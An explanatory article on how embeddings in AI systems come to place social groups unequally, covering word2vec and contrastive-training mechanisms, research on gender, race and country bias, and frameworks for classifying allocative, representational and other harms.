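# How biased embeddings in AI systems disadvantage social groups

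## What is an embedding, and how can it be biased?

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a word, a document, a picture or a person's record, so that a computer can compare these items by how close their numbers are. Search engines, recommendation services, tools that sort job applications and the language models behind chatbots all use embeddings. Models learn embeddings mostly from text and images that people have produced, and the embeddings can place social groups unequally. For example, a woman's name may be further from "engineer" than a man's name is. A system that acts on such distances can then give one group fewer interviews, worse search results or a demeaning portrayal, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to do so.

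### From words to vectors

Linguists noticed in the 1950s that words with similar meanings occur near similar words. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor", for instance, both occur near "eye" and "examined". *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) begins its account with the simplest way to put this into numbers, which is to count the words that occur near each word. In Wikipedia text, "digital" occurs near "data" 1,683 times, near "computer" 1,670 times and near "pie" 5 times. The counts for "cherry" are 8, 2 and 442. Each word's counts form a vector, a list of numbers that can also be read as a position in space. The embedding space is the set of all positions that such vectors can take.

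Counting produces vectors with tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero. Word2vec, a program from 2013 that made embeddings popular, produces vectors of only a few hundred numbers. It gives every word a random vector and then works through a large body of text. When it reaches the phrase "apricot jam", it shifts the vectors for "apricot" and "jam" slightly towards each other and shifts "apricot" away from a few words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy". The program estimates the probability that a word c really occurs near a word w as 1 / (1 + exp(−c · w)), where c · w is the dot product, calculated by multiplying the two words' vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts the vectors until real neighbours get high probabilities and random words get low ones. Nobody defines any of the words, and the individual numbers in a finished vector have no clear meaning.

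The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of u. The division matters because frequent words have longer count vectors, which would make their plain dot products larger. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. On the Wikipedia counts, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

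### Kinds of embedding and their uses

Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word. The word "bank" therefore has the same vector in a sentence about withdrawing money and in one about a swimmer by a river, an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, produces contextual embeddings instead, computing a new vector for "bank" each time from the words around it. Large language models still start from one fixed vector per word or word fragment, and *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) found that these starting vectors are already rich in information about meaning.

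A sentence embedding represents a whole sentence or document as a single vector, for example by averaging the contextual vectors of its words. Many recent sentence embedding models were developed from large language models; the *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* (2025) lists OpenAI's text-embedding-3 and Qwen3-Embedding as examples. Joint image-text embeddings put pictures and words into one space. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captioned pictures to place each picture near its caption, so users can compare a photograph directly with the word "doctor". Much of the early research on bias examined static word vectors, such as those from word2vec, and its findings do not necessarily hold for products sold today. Contextual encoders now give the strongest sentence embeddings, as *StaRSE* (2026) notes.

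Embeddings have four main uses:

- **Ranking** sorts items by closeness to a query, for instance résumés by closeness to a job advert.
- **Retrieval** picks the nearest few items out of a large store.
- **Classification** feeds the vector to a further program that assigns a label, such as an occupation.
- **Guiding generation** covers image generators that work from the embedding of a written prompt, and chatbots that draw on documents found by retrieval.

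The downstream system is the final product or decision process that uses the embeddings. Its builder often gets them ready-made from another organisation.

### A worked example

Suppose an embedding space has only two axes. Axis 1 measures programming content. Axis 2 measures association with men, and negative values mean association with women. An advert for a programmer sits at (0.96, 0.28), so it is mostly about programming but leans towards men. Three résumés arrive, two of them identical except for the name at the top. All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between any two is their dot product, which is the sum of a contribution from each axis.

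| Résumé | Vector | From axis 1 | From axis 2 | Cosine with advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, man's name | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.92 | +0.08 | 1.00 |
| Weaker, man's name | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.77 | +0.17 | 0.94 |
| Strong, woman's name | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.92 | −0.08 | 0.84 |

The weaker man outranks the stronger woman because, although she is ahead of him by 0.15 on programming, she is behind by 0.25 on the gender axis. If the recruiter interviews the top two, she gets no interview. The recruiter couldn't tell why from her score alone, since 0.84 looks like a respectable match.

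The advert's embedding contributes as much to the bias as the résumés' embeddings do, so an auditor needs to check both. If the advert were at (1, 0), with no lean towards either sex, the three cosines would be 0.96, 0.80 and 0.96, and the name would make no difference.

Real embeddings have hundreds of unlabeled axes or more, and gender need not line up with any one of them, but the same arithmetic applies. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) used a statistical method to rotate embeddings onto axes that people can interpret. They read the cosine as a sum of similarities over those axes, much as in the table.

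A cosine score of 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied a family of linear models used by recommendation services. They proved that, for one common training method, stretching or shrinking individual axes can change the cosines between items without changing any of the model's predictions. In an extreme case, every item has a cosine of zero with every other item. The proof covers only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep ones. One remedy they suggest is to train the model on cosine similarity from the start. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) also treats cosine as reliable for some text encoders but not others, and offers a simple check.

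### How the subject began

The résumé example resembles one in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that made the problem widely known. In its hypothetical example, a search for computer science doctoral students returns two web pages that are identical except for the names John and Mary. A search engine that used word embeddings would rank John's page higher.

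Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word2vec vectors for 3 million words and phrases, trained on Google News. Researchers already knew that such vectors could solve analogies by subtraction, because man − woman is close to king − queen. The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies based on the pair "she" and "he" and had ten American crowd workers judge each one. In 29 of the analogies, such as the pairing of "nurse" with "surgeon", at least five of the ten workers found a gender stereotype.

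The famous analogies are weaker evidence than they look. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) points out that the standard code cannot return a word that was in the question, so it could not complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor". When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction, the standard method returned "doctor", and for the programmer analogy it returned "computer programmer". They accepted that embeddings contain human biases but doubted that analogies are a good way to show them. Their objection does not apply to another result, which involves no analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupation words by how far each leaned towards "she" or "he", and the ranking correlated with the crowd workers' ratings of stereotype (0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The ranking was much the same in a GloVe embedding trained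 on web pages.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) were working on the problem at the same time. In their August 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, they warned against reading much into single pairs of words. If "programmer" lies closer to "man" than to "woman", that suggests a stereotype but is far from proving one. They compared whole sets of words instead, with a test based on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts such as flowers and pleasantness. Their version uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

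*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), published in *Science*, applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words and word-like units from the web, and reproduced every human association it examined. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, and European American names were closer to them than African American names were. Some of these names came from a field experiment in which otherwise identical résumés drew 50% more interview offers under European American names. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words. The vectors also reflected facts about the world. How strongly they associated 50 occupation words with women correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs in the United States. The same numbers can therefore reflect both an accurate statistic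 and a stereotype, which makes it hard to say which part of an embedding is the bias.

The historian Ben Schmidt had earlier developed his own method for removing gender from embeddings, which Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge. In Sapping Attention's *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (2016), he contrasted one team's hope of identifying a prejudice and removing it with linear algebra with another team's view that bias and meaning are entangled. He respected the modesty of the second view but worried that it excused engineers too easily. He thought engineers hardly needed a professional ethicist to see that a job-recommendation engine should be debiased.

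### What counts as bias

The word "bias" is part of the difficulty, because in machine learning it can mean any prior information, and no system could act intelligently without some. Caliskan and colleagues therefore call a bias "stereotyped" when it comes from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and they call actions based on it "prejudiced". The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* argues instead that a measurement can be biased only with respect to something it is supposed to measure. Word vectors are a fair record of how people have used English, and a scholar who studies gender in old novels would want the skew left in. But the same vectors are a very poor measure of how professional a job applicant is. This argument seems right, and it means that one cannot decide whether an embedding is acceptable without knowing what people will use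 it for.

Even with the use fixed, researchers apply the word to three different faults.

**Skewed association** is the fault in the résumé example. "Nurse" lies fairly near both "woman" and "man", but it is closer to "woman", and Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that this difference suggests bias. "Brother" should lie closer to "man", because the word is male by definition. The skew can also affect how close two words are when neither mentions gender. "Receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their calculation gender accounts for 67% of its similarity to "softball".

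**Blurring** occurs when the members of a group lie too close to one another or to some other group. When an under-represented group's embeddings merge with those of a similar, larger group, this is usually called collapse. *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2023) further trained a BERT model on about 400,000 online biographies from 28 occupations. The biographies of female attorneys ended up closer to those of female paralegals than to those of male attorneys. The average distance to the paralegals was 0.94 times the distance to the male attorneys. The gap is small, but in a sound embedding the ratio would exceed 1. Similarly, the biographies of female surgeons were closer to those of female dentists than to those of male surgeons, with a ratio of 0.95.

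Embeddings can also make country names hard to tell apart. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) reports that in BERT's embedding space, France has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59. A search tool that treated every similarity of at least 0.7 as a match would confuse Haiti with other places far more often than it would France. The general trend is weaker than the contrast between these two countries, since how often a country's name appears in the training text explains only 8% of the variation in average similarity.

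**Thin representation** means the vectors carry less information about one group than about another. Zhou and colleagues hid the country name in 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 134 countries and had BERT fill the gap. It was right 42% of the time for countries that appear often in its training text and 26% of the time for those that appear rarely, which tend to be poorer. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) found that the vectors for a South American or African country's name vary less from sentence to sentence than those for a North American or European one. Both studies concern countries and older models, so they are only indirect evidence about people and current products. In hiring, for example, a ranking tool could score the strong and weak candidates of one group almost alike, and so fail to recognise the strongest, without favouring any group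 on average.

One fault in an embedding can be mistaken for another. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained embeddings on social media posts from different American metropolitan areas and found that negative associations with Black names tracked several measures of racial hostility there. How often the names appeared in the posts entirely explained this link, so the apparent regional differences in attitude in the vectors reflected differences in name frequency.

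## How does training place social groups unequally?

An embedding model learns where to place women and men, or people of different races, from its training data and the rule that adjusts its vectors during training. Either the data or the rule can leave one group worse placed than another.

### Copying patterns in text

If writers put "she" near "nurse" more often than "he", word2vec's training moves "nurse" closer to "she". Words with similar neighbours also end up close together, even if they never share a sentence. GloVe uses the same kind of co-occurrence. According to Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, compressing this information into about 300 numbers per word substantially amplifies the associations in it, and an earlier pilot with raw co-occurrence figures gave much weaker results.

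Embeddings can reproduce patterns in society quite accurately. Besides the 0.90 correlation for American occupations, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the embeddings' gender associations for first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jordan, and figures from the 1990 census.

Other researchers found weaker links. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) compares word2vec vectors trained on Google News with American employment figures. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) makes a similar comparison for the United Kingdom, and *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) does so for Japan. The last column of the table below shows the square of the correlation.

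| Study | Workforce | Correlation with women's share of jobs | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | United States, 2015 | 0.90 | 81% |
| Garg and colleagues | United States, 2015 | 0.68 | 46% |
| *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* | United Kingdom | 0.57 | 32% |
| *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* | Japan, 1900–1998 | 0.36 | 13% |

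These figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different text and lists of jobs. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also simplified their list by merging chemical engineers into "engineer" and dropping jobs that no single word covers. But 0.90 is clearly at the high end, and treating word vectors as a reliable record of who does which job would be a mistake.

Part of the difference reflects stereotypes. Garg and colleagues ran a regression that included both the actual share of women in each occupation and crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female it is. The ratings still predicted the occupation's gender bias in the embedding, but the actual share of women was no longer a significant predictor. The raters were Americans on an online marketplace for small tasks, who may not represent the country. Still, the result fits how embeddings are trained, because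 they learn from what people write about jobs, which may not match who does them.

Embeddings also reflect the period in which their training text was written. Garg and colleagues examined separate embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century and found that occupation words became, on average, less associated with men between the 1950s and the 1990s, as women's share of those jobs grew. A tool trained mostly on older text could therefore rank today's job applicants according to an older division of labour between men and women.

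Writers also mention some people more than others. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) looked for gendered words in sentences that mention any of 220 occupations in Dolma, the text collection used to train the open language model OLMo. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%. For most occupations, women made up a smaller share of the mentions than of the workforce. Even healthcare support, where most workers are women, was split almost evenly in the text. The basic OLMo model's output underrepresented women slightly more than its training text did.

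The vectors inside large language models show similar patterns. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, computed average contextual vectors for 470 first names in four open models. They measured each vector along a gender direction derived from word pairs such as "she" and "he". A name's position correlated with the share of women among Americans who have that name. Mentioning nursing in the context shifted a name towards the female end, and mentioning comedy as a job shifted it towards the male end. Gender and occupation therefore influence each other in these models, and an applicant's occupation can change where a model places the name on the résumé along the gender direction.

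Copying from training text does not fully explain the bias in recent models. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3 write stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. The model made these characters female more often than American employment figures would suggest, except in heavily male occupations. The later stages of training, which turn a basic model into an assistant, strengthened this tendency. By the last stage, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the basic model. The text used in the first of these stages contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, too small a difference to explain the change. A current model may therefore lean differently from its training text, and may not always lean towards men.

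That study concerns generated stories, not embeddings. It may still matter for embeddings because some embedding models, such as the job-matching model in *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025), are now trained on artificially generated text.

### Rare names and thin vectors

Training has a different problem with words that rarely appear in the text. Word2vec starts each word's vector at a random position and moves it a little each time the word occurs. The vector for a common name ends up reflecting how people write about those who have it, but the vector for a very rare name has moved only a few times, so much of its position is still random.

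Rare names also limited the early research. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to drop some African American names from their tests because they appeared too seldom, even in a very large collection of web text. They randomly removed the same number of European American names to keep the sets equal in size. Their result on African American names therefore covers only the more common ones, and it is unclear how the embedding represented the rarest.

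Current language models can handle names they have hardly seen. A tokenizer, which cuts text into units, keeps many common words whole and breaks rarer ones into fragments, each with its own vector. "Emily" may be one unit, while "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee". In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register through 12 tokenizers and found that only 4,052 were single units in all 12.

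Among 7,469 fairly common names with a clear demographic association, 47.2% of the names associated with white people were a single unit in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of the names associated with Black people. The share was highest for white men's names, at 64.8%, and lowest for Black women's, at 12.1%. For names associated with Asian and Pacific Islander people it was 46.4%, almost the same as for white people's names, so association with a minority group does not by itself make a name more likely to be split.

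Frequency and length explain part of the gap. After Nayeem and Rafiei controlled for both, the odds that a Black-associated name was a single unit were 0.42 times those for a white-associated name. They measured frequency by counting people in the voter register, and could not observe how often each name occurs in the models' training text. Part of the remaining gap could exist because a name that is common in Florida can be rare in print if journalists and Wikipedia editors seldom write about people who have it.

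To test whether models handle split names as well as whole ones, Nayeem and Rafiei made 200 pairs, each with one whole and one split name, matched on racial and gender association, frequency and length. They placed the names in prompts about a fellowship, a job, a medical assessment and a loan. They then took the probabilities of adjectives such as "excellent" and "lacking" from a middle layer of each model and combined them into a score. Whole and split names scored differently on all four tasks, although the differences varied considerably between models. They do not claim that splitting is the cause, since the names in a pair may also differ in how much the model's training data contains about them.

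Farnadi, Havaei and Rostamzadeh (2024), in *Position*, argue that poor embeddings of marginalised communities are the root of many other failings, including lower accuracy, invented facts and leaks of private data. They say that a model with too little data about a community "flattens" it, losing the differences between its members, and memorises individual records instead of learning general patterns. They report no new experiment, and this chain of causes is plausible but largely untested. The most direct evidence on one part of it, whether scarce data leads to poor embeddings and then to errors, comes from research on contrastive training.

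### Contrastive training

Contrastive training extends word2vec's push and pull to whole pictures and sentences. For each item, the program makes or finds a similar one, such as an altered copy of the same photograph, and pulls the two vectors together. It pushes the vectors of other items away. CLIP's training used a variant of this method. Nobody has to label the items, so developers can use very large collections from the internet, where small social groups still make up only a small share of the items.

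Maity and colleagues studied what this does to an under-represented group. They write the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, called the loss, as follows:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/dᵢ) Σⱼ e(i, j) · log [ exp(vᵢ · vⱼ / τ) / ( (1/n) Σₗ exp(vᵢ · vₗ / τ) ) ]

Here vᵢ is the vector of item i, and n is the number of items. e(i, j) is 1 if items i and j count as similar and 0 if not, and dᵢ is the number of items similar to i. All vectors have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. The temperature τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The top of the fraction rewards the model for placing similar items close together, while the bottom penalises it for placing an item close to everything else.

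The only information the loss takes from the raw pictures or texts is which pairs count as similar. Maity and colleagues could therefore replace the data with a network of links, known as a stochastic block model. Each item belongs to one of K groups. Group k makes up a share πₖ of the data, and an item from group k is linked to an item from group m with probability αₖₘ. Similar groups, such as cars and trucks, have many links between them.

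Their theorem assumes that the model is flexible enough to give any item any position. As the number of items grows without limit, all the items in group k then get the same vector, hₖ. These vectors minimise

−Σₖ πₖ Σₘ wₖₘ (hₖ · hₘ / τ) + Σₖ πₖ log Σₘ πₘ exp(hₖ · hₘ / τ)

where wₖₘ = πₘαₖₘ / Σⱼ πⱼαₖⱼ is the fraction of group k's links that lead to group m. The first part is the pull and the second is the push. Researchers call this shrinking of each group to a single point neural collapse. It also happens when all groups are the same size, in which case the points spread out evenly. Trouble arises when the groups differ in size, because the points of two groups can then move together.

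Suppose there are three groups, and only the first two resemble each other. Two items from the same group are linked with probability 0.8, and an item from group 1 is linked to one from group 2 with probability 0.4. If all three groups are equally large, a third of group 1's links lead to group 2. If group 1 shrinks to 1/64 of the data and the other two groups share the rest equally, 94% of its links lead to group 2, because group 1 has so few other members to link to. Almost all of the pull on group 1's items is then towards group 2.

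The push does little to prevent this. Groups 2 and 3 make up nearly all the data, so the loss is lowest when they sit far apart, and group 1's position depends on theirs. Both large groups push group 1 away, but only group 2 also pulls it in, so it ends up beside group 2. The loss includes no reward for keeping a small group recognisable.

Maity and colleagues simulated a case of this kind, cutting the first group from 64 items to 16 and then to 4. Its cosine similarity with the second group rose from 0.52 to 0.70 and then to 0.83. In the limit of the theorem, with a linking probability of 0.4, the two groups became identical once the first fell below 1/64 of the data. With a linking probability of 0.1, they stayed distinct however small the first group was. A rare group therefore merges with a larger one only if it also resembles it.

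### What happened to images

The theory assumes an ideal model, so Maity and colleagues also trained real ones on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten equally large classes. They cut one class at a time to 1% of its images and compared the average cosine distance between two classes with the distance in a model trained on the full set. The distance between automobiles and trucks fell to 0.78 of its full-set value when automobiles were scarce, and to 0.83 when trucks were scarce. Ships also moved closer to airplanes, and horses to deer.

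The merger was only partial, since automobiles and trucks kept more than three quarters of their original distance. The scarce class, automobiles, also spread out slightly rather than shrinking to a point. Automobiles lay 1.04 times as far from one another as before, according to the slides for Maity and colleagues' conference talk. The theorem correctly predicted which class would move towards which, but the movement was smaller than predicted.

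They call a ratio below 1 "representation harm", a term that here describes distances and does not mean that anyone has been portrayed in a demeaning way. This usage draws on work such as *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), which models stereotyping as a shift of every member p of a group towards one typical member c, so that p becomes (1 − α)p + αc. At α = 0 nothing moves, and at α = 1 every member coincides with c. In that model a group moves towards one of its own members, whereas the automobiles moved towards a different class.

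Maity and colleagues next asked how much the changed embeddings contribute to errors. They trained a simple classifier to name the class of each picture from its embedding, in three versions:

- **Balanced throughout:** both the embedding model and the classifier learned from equal classes.
- **Scarce in the embeddings only:** the embedding model saw 1% of one class, but the classifier learned from equal classes.
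- **Scarce throughout:** both saw 1% of that class.

The difference between the first two versions is the damage that passes through the embeddings, and the difference between the last two comes from the classifier's own lack of examples. Separating an effect by the route it takes is called mediation analysis.

When a class was scarce only in the training of the embeddings, accuracy on that class fell by 7.9 percentage points for trucks and 15.5 for deer, the smallest and largest drops among the six highlighted classes. However, the embeddings were a minor cause of the most common error, mistaking automobiles for trucks. When automobiles were scarce throughout training, the share mistaken for trucks rose by 79.8 percentage points, of which only 6.2 points, about 8% of the rise, came through the embeddings. With SimSiam, another method of training the embeddings, 14.5 points came through them.

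Judging by these numbers, a company that buys embeddings and trains its own classifier could avoid most of the worst confusion by balancing the classifier's training examples. It would still lose some accuracy on the scarce class, which it could not recover without better embeddings. All of this causal evidence comes from image classes such as automobiles and deer. It demonstrates a mechanism that could affect groups of people, but does not measure how large that effect would be.

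### What happened to biographies

The evidence on people comes from the online biographies described earlier. The BERT model, which was trained with a contrastive method, placed female attorneys closer to female paralegals than to male attorneys (a ratio of 0.94). Several other pairs showed the same pattern, with female architects closer to female interior designers than to male architects (0.95) and male nurses closer to male dentists than to female nurses (0.97).

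Attorneys make up 8.3% of the biographies, and about 38% of them are women, whereas paralegals make up only 0.4%. Female attorneys therefore outnumber female paralegals by about nine to one. The attorney result doesn't fit the explanation that a small group merged into a larger one, because any merger caused by scarcity would have absorbed the paralegals into the attorneys.

The ratio also has a simpler possible explanation. Biographies of women share words such as "she" and "her", which could bring the embeddings of women in different jobs closer together even if every group were the same size. That would be skewed association rather than collapse. Maity and colleagues could not separate the two because they had no balanced set of biographies to compare with. The image experiment included a balanced comparison, so it is the stronger evidence that scarcity causes the effect.

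Maity and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict each person's occupation from the embedding, after weighting the examples so that men and women counted equally within each job. Its errors did not reflect the closeness of female attorneys to female paralegals in the embedding. They suggest that the classifier used only the features that distinguish occupations, while the distance depends on all the features. Other errors did match the geometry. The classifier tended to mislabel female surgeons as dentists but male surgeons as physicians. It classified surgeons of both sexes correctly about equally often, so an audit that compared only accuracy would have missed this difference.

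The classifier was least accurate for paralegals. It correctly identified just 14% of the women and 11% of the men, and misclassified most of the rest as attorneys. The theory predicts this for a rare group that resembles a common one, but here the rare group is an occupation, and the errors affected both sexes similarly. Giving each occupation equal weight in the classifier's training reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

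Maity and colleagues also tested boosted contrastive learning on the images. This training method is meant to help under-represented items without anyone labelling them. When automobiles were scarce, it raised the distance between automobiles and trucks from 0.78 to 0.83 of the original and cut the accuracy lost through the embeddings from 9.5 points to 5.3. Their theory suggests two stronger steps: giving small groups more weight in the loss and changing which items count as similar. Both require developers to know who belongs to which group, which they seldom do for text and pictures collected from the internet.

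### Newer theory and current models

Mathematicians have since confirmed that contrastive training can merge small groups, though not always in the same way. In *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026) consider one large class and several equally small ones. They prove that, for the most widely used form of the loss, all the small classes end up at a single point opposite the large class once the large class holds about 93% of the data. The proof guarantees the merger at that level, but it may begin earlier. The small classes merge with one another rather than with the large class because similar pairs always come from within one class, so nothing links a small class to the large one. If the same happened to social groups, a model could distinguish the majority from everyone else but not one minority from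 another.

Small classes can merge in contrastive training, and *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) notes that they also merge in ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples if the imbalance is severe enough.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, analyse training in a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. A feature that is rare in the data ends up with a weaker signal, roughly in proportion to how common it is relative to the most common feature. Fewer of the network's units specialise in a single feature, and more respond to a mixture. This would produce thin representation as well as blurring. But Liao and colleagues also conclude that a larger network can represent the rare features. Current embedding models are far larger than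 the BERT model and the image networks that Maity and colleagues trained, so the effect could be weaker in current models.

No experiment seems to have settled whether collapse affects how current models represent people. The 2026 papers analyse abstract classes and features, and tests of how current models represent people have mostly looked for skewed associations. For example, *Unified Work Embeddings* reports significant associations between gender and occupation in its contrastively trained model, but its test cannot detect a merger. To find out, researchers would have to train a current model twice, once on balanced text and once with less text about one group, and compare the distances, as Maity and colleagues did with automobiles.

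## What harms can follow, and how are they classified?

Maity and colleagues define "representation harm" in terms of distances between vectors. Most researchers who classify harms instead ask what people lose or how a system portrays them.

### Allocative and representational harm

The usual division is between allocative and representational harms, and it comes from *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a resource or opportunity, such as a loan or a job interview, from members of a group. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, for instance by stereotyping, demeaning or erasing it.

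Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* covers a lecture in which Crawford illustrated both kinds of harm. For allocative harm, she described a hypothetical bank whose system keeps rejecting mortgage applications from women. For representational harm, she cited Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as "gorillas". Representational harm can occur even if nobody loses a loan or a job, but it can also lead to allocative harm. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney reported that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. These advertisements associate Black people with crime, and an employer who looks up an applicant might act on that association.

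Crawford said on Microsoft Research's podcast (2018) that she and her co-authors had analysed earlier computer science papers on bias and found that they dealt mainly with allocative harm, such as the loss of a job, bail or credit. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) found a different balance in its review of 146 papers about bias in systems that process text, 54 of them on embeddings. The review recorded which harms each paper gave as its stated motive and which harms the paper's technique could measure or reduce.

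| Category | Papers with this motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

"Questionable correlations" are links between a system's behaviour and features of language typical of a group. A paper can be counted in several rows. Another 20 papers were surveys or frameworks.

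Some 16% of the papers (first row) named both an immediate representational harm and a more distant allocative one, usually a hypothetical effect on résumé filtering. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to do this because embeddings feed into other systems. Many of them used the hypothetical effect to justify their choice of problem but never measured it.

Part of the reason may be that vision and language systems do not typically allocate opportunities or resources, as Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*. This is less true of an embedding model used in résumé search, which can affect who is considered for a job.

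Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat representational harm as harmful in its own right. Drawing on sociolinguistics, they argue that labels and stereotypes pass on beliefs about which groups rank above others, and that those beliefs help to justify unequal treatment. If they are right, research on stereotypes is worthwhile even without a hypothetical effect on hiring, though researchers who claim to protect job applicants should measure what happens to them.

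### Five classes of harm

A two-class scheme leaves out many harms. In *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms described in them into five classes.

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces the low standing of a social group | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of Black women |
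| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities, resources or information from a marginalised group | A matching tool puts men's résumés first |
| Quality-of-service | A system works less well for one group than for others | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | Technology damages relations between people, or a person's sense of self and control | Shopping software infers a pregnancy that the customer has not disclosed |
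| Social system | Effects on society as a whole | Misinformation spreads, or inequality grows |

Quality-of-service harm includes both errors and the extra work some people do to avoid them, such as changing how they speak so that a voice assistant understands them. Some people who have to do this told researchers that they felt excluded. Privacy violations, which are classified as interpersonal harm, are relevant to embeddings because a vector can contain information about a person's gender or ethnicity that the person never stated.

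Shelby and colleagues found strong agreement in the literature on the first three classes and developed the other two as they sorted the material. Researchers still define the first three differently. Blodgett and colleagues counted unequal performance as a representational harm, whereas Shelby and colleagues treat it as a separate class. When a user gets worse answers after disclosing a disability, *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disabled people, lists this under representational harm with the label "allocational harms, QoS". Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, keep the three classes separate but expect poor service to lead to the other two harms. For example, someone who gets worse help from an AI tool at work may earn less as a result. Counts of how often each harm occurs therefore depend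 on which scheme the researcher used.

The labels are still useful. *Back to the Communities* (2025), which applies the five classes to image generators, warns that a vague term like "algorithmic bias" can hide how serious the consequences are and who bears them. Shelby and colleagues also warn that a tidy list can keep people from noticing harms that are not on it, and their own sources were mostly academic and mostly Western.

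### One output or many

Some harms are visible in a single output. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) calls these instance harms and gives a slur as the example. A distributional harm appears only across many outputs. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless on its own, but a model that makes doctors male more often than any other gender, when the context leaves the gender open, may be doing harm.

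The two harms need different measurements. A developer can count slurs and try to reduce their number, but in the example of the doctors she has to compare groups, since no single sentence needs correcting.

"Distributional" can also refer to how society shares out goods such as jobs and loans, and the two senses do not always apply together. The pattern of male doctors is distributional in the statistical sense, although nobody has received a smaller share of anything. If a system told an applicant that a job was closed to women, one output would be enough to show the unfair distribution of jobs. Ranking by embeddings tends to produce harm that is distributional in both senses, in that social groups receive unequal benefits, burdens or quality of service, and the inequality becomes visible only when someone compares many cases.

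Rauh and colleagues also ask who is harmed. It may be the people a text describes, its readers, the person or group it seems to speak for, or society at large. They compared 17 benchmarks, which are standard tests for language models. Thirteen tested for distributional harm in the statistical sense, and in all but three the people described were among those at risk. None of the 17 measured who received jobs, loans or any other resource.

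### Effects on minds and the meaning of words

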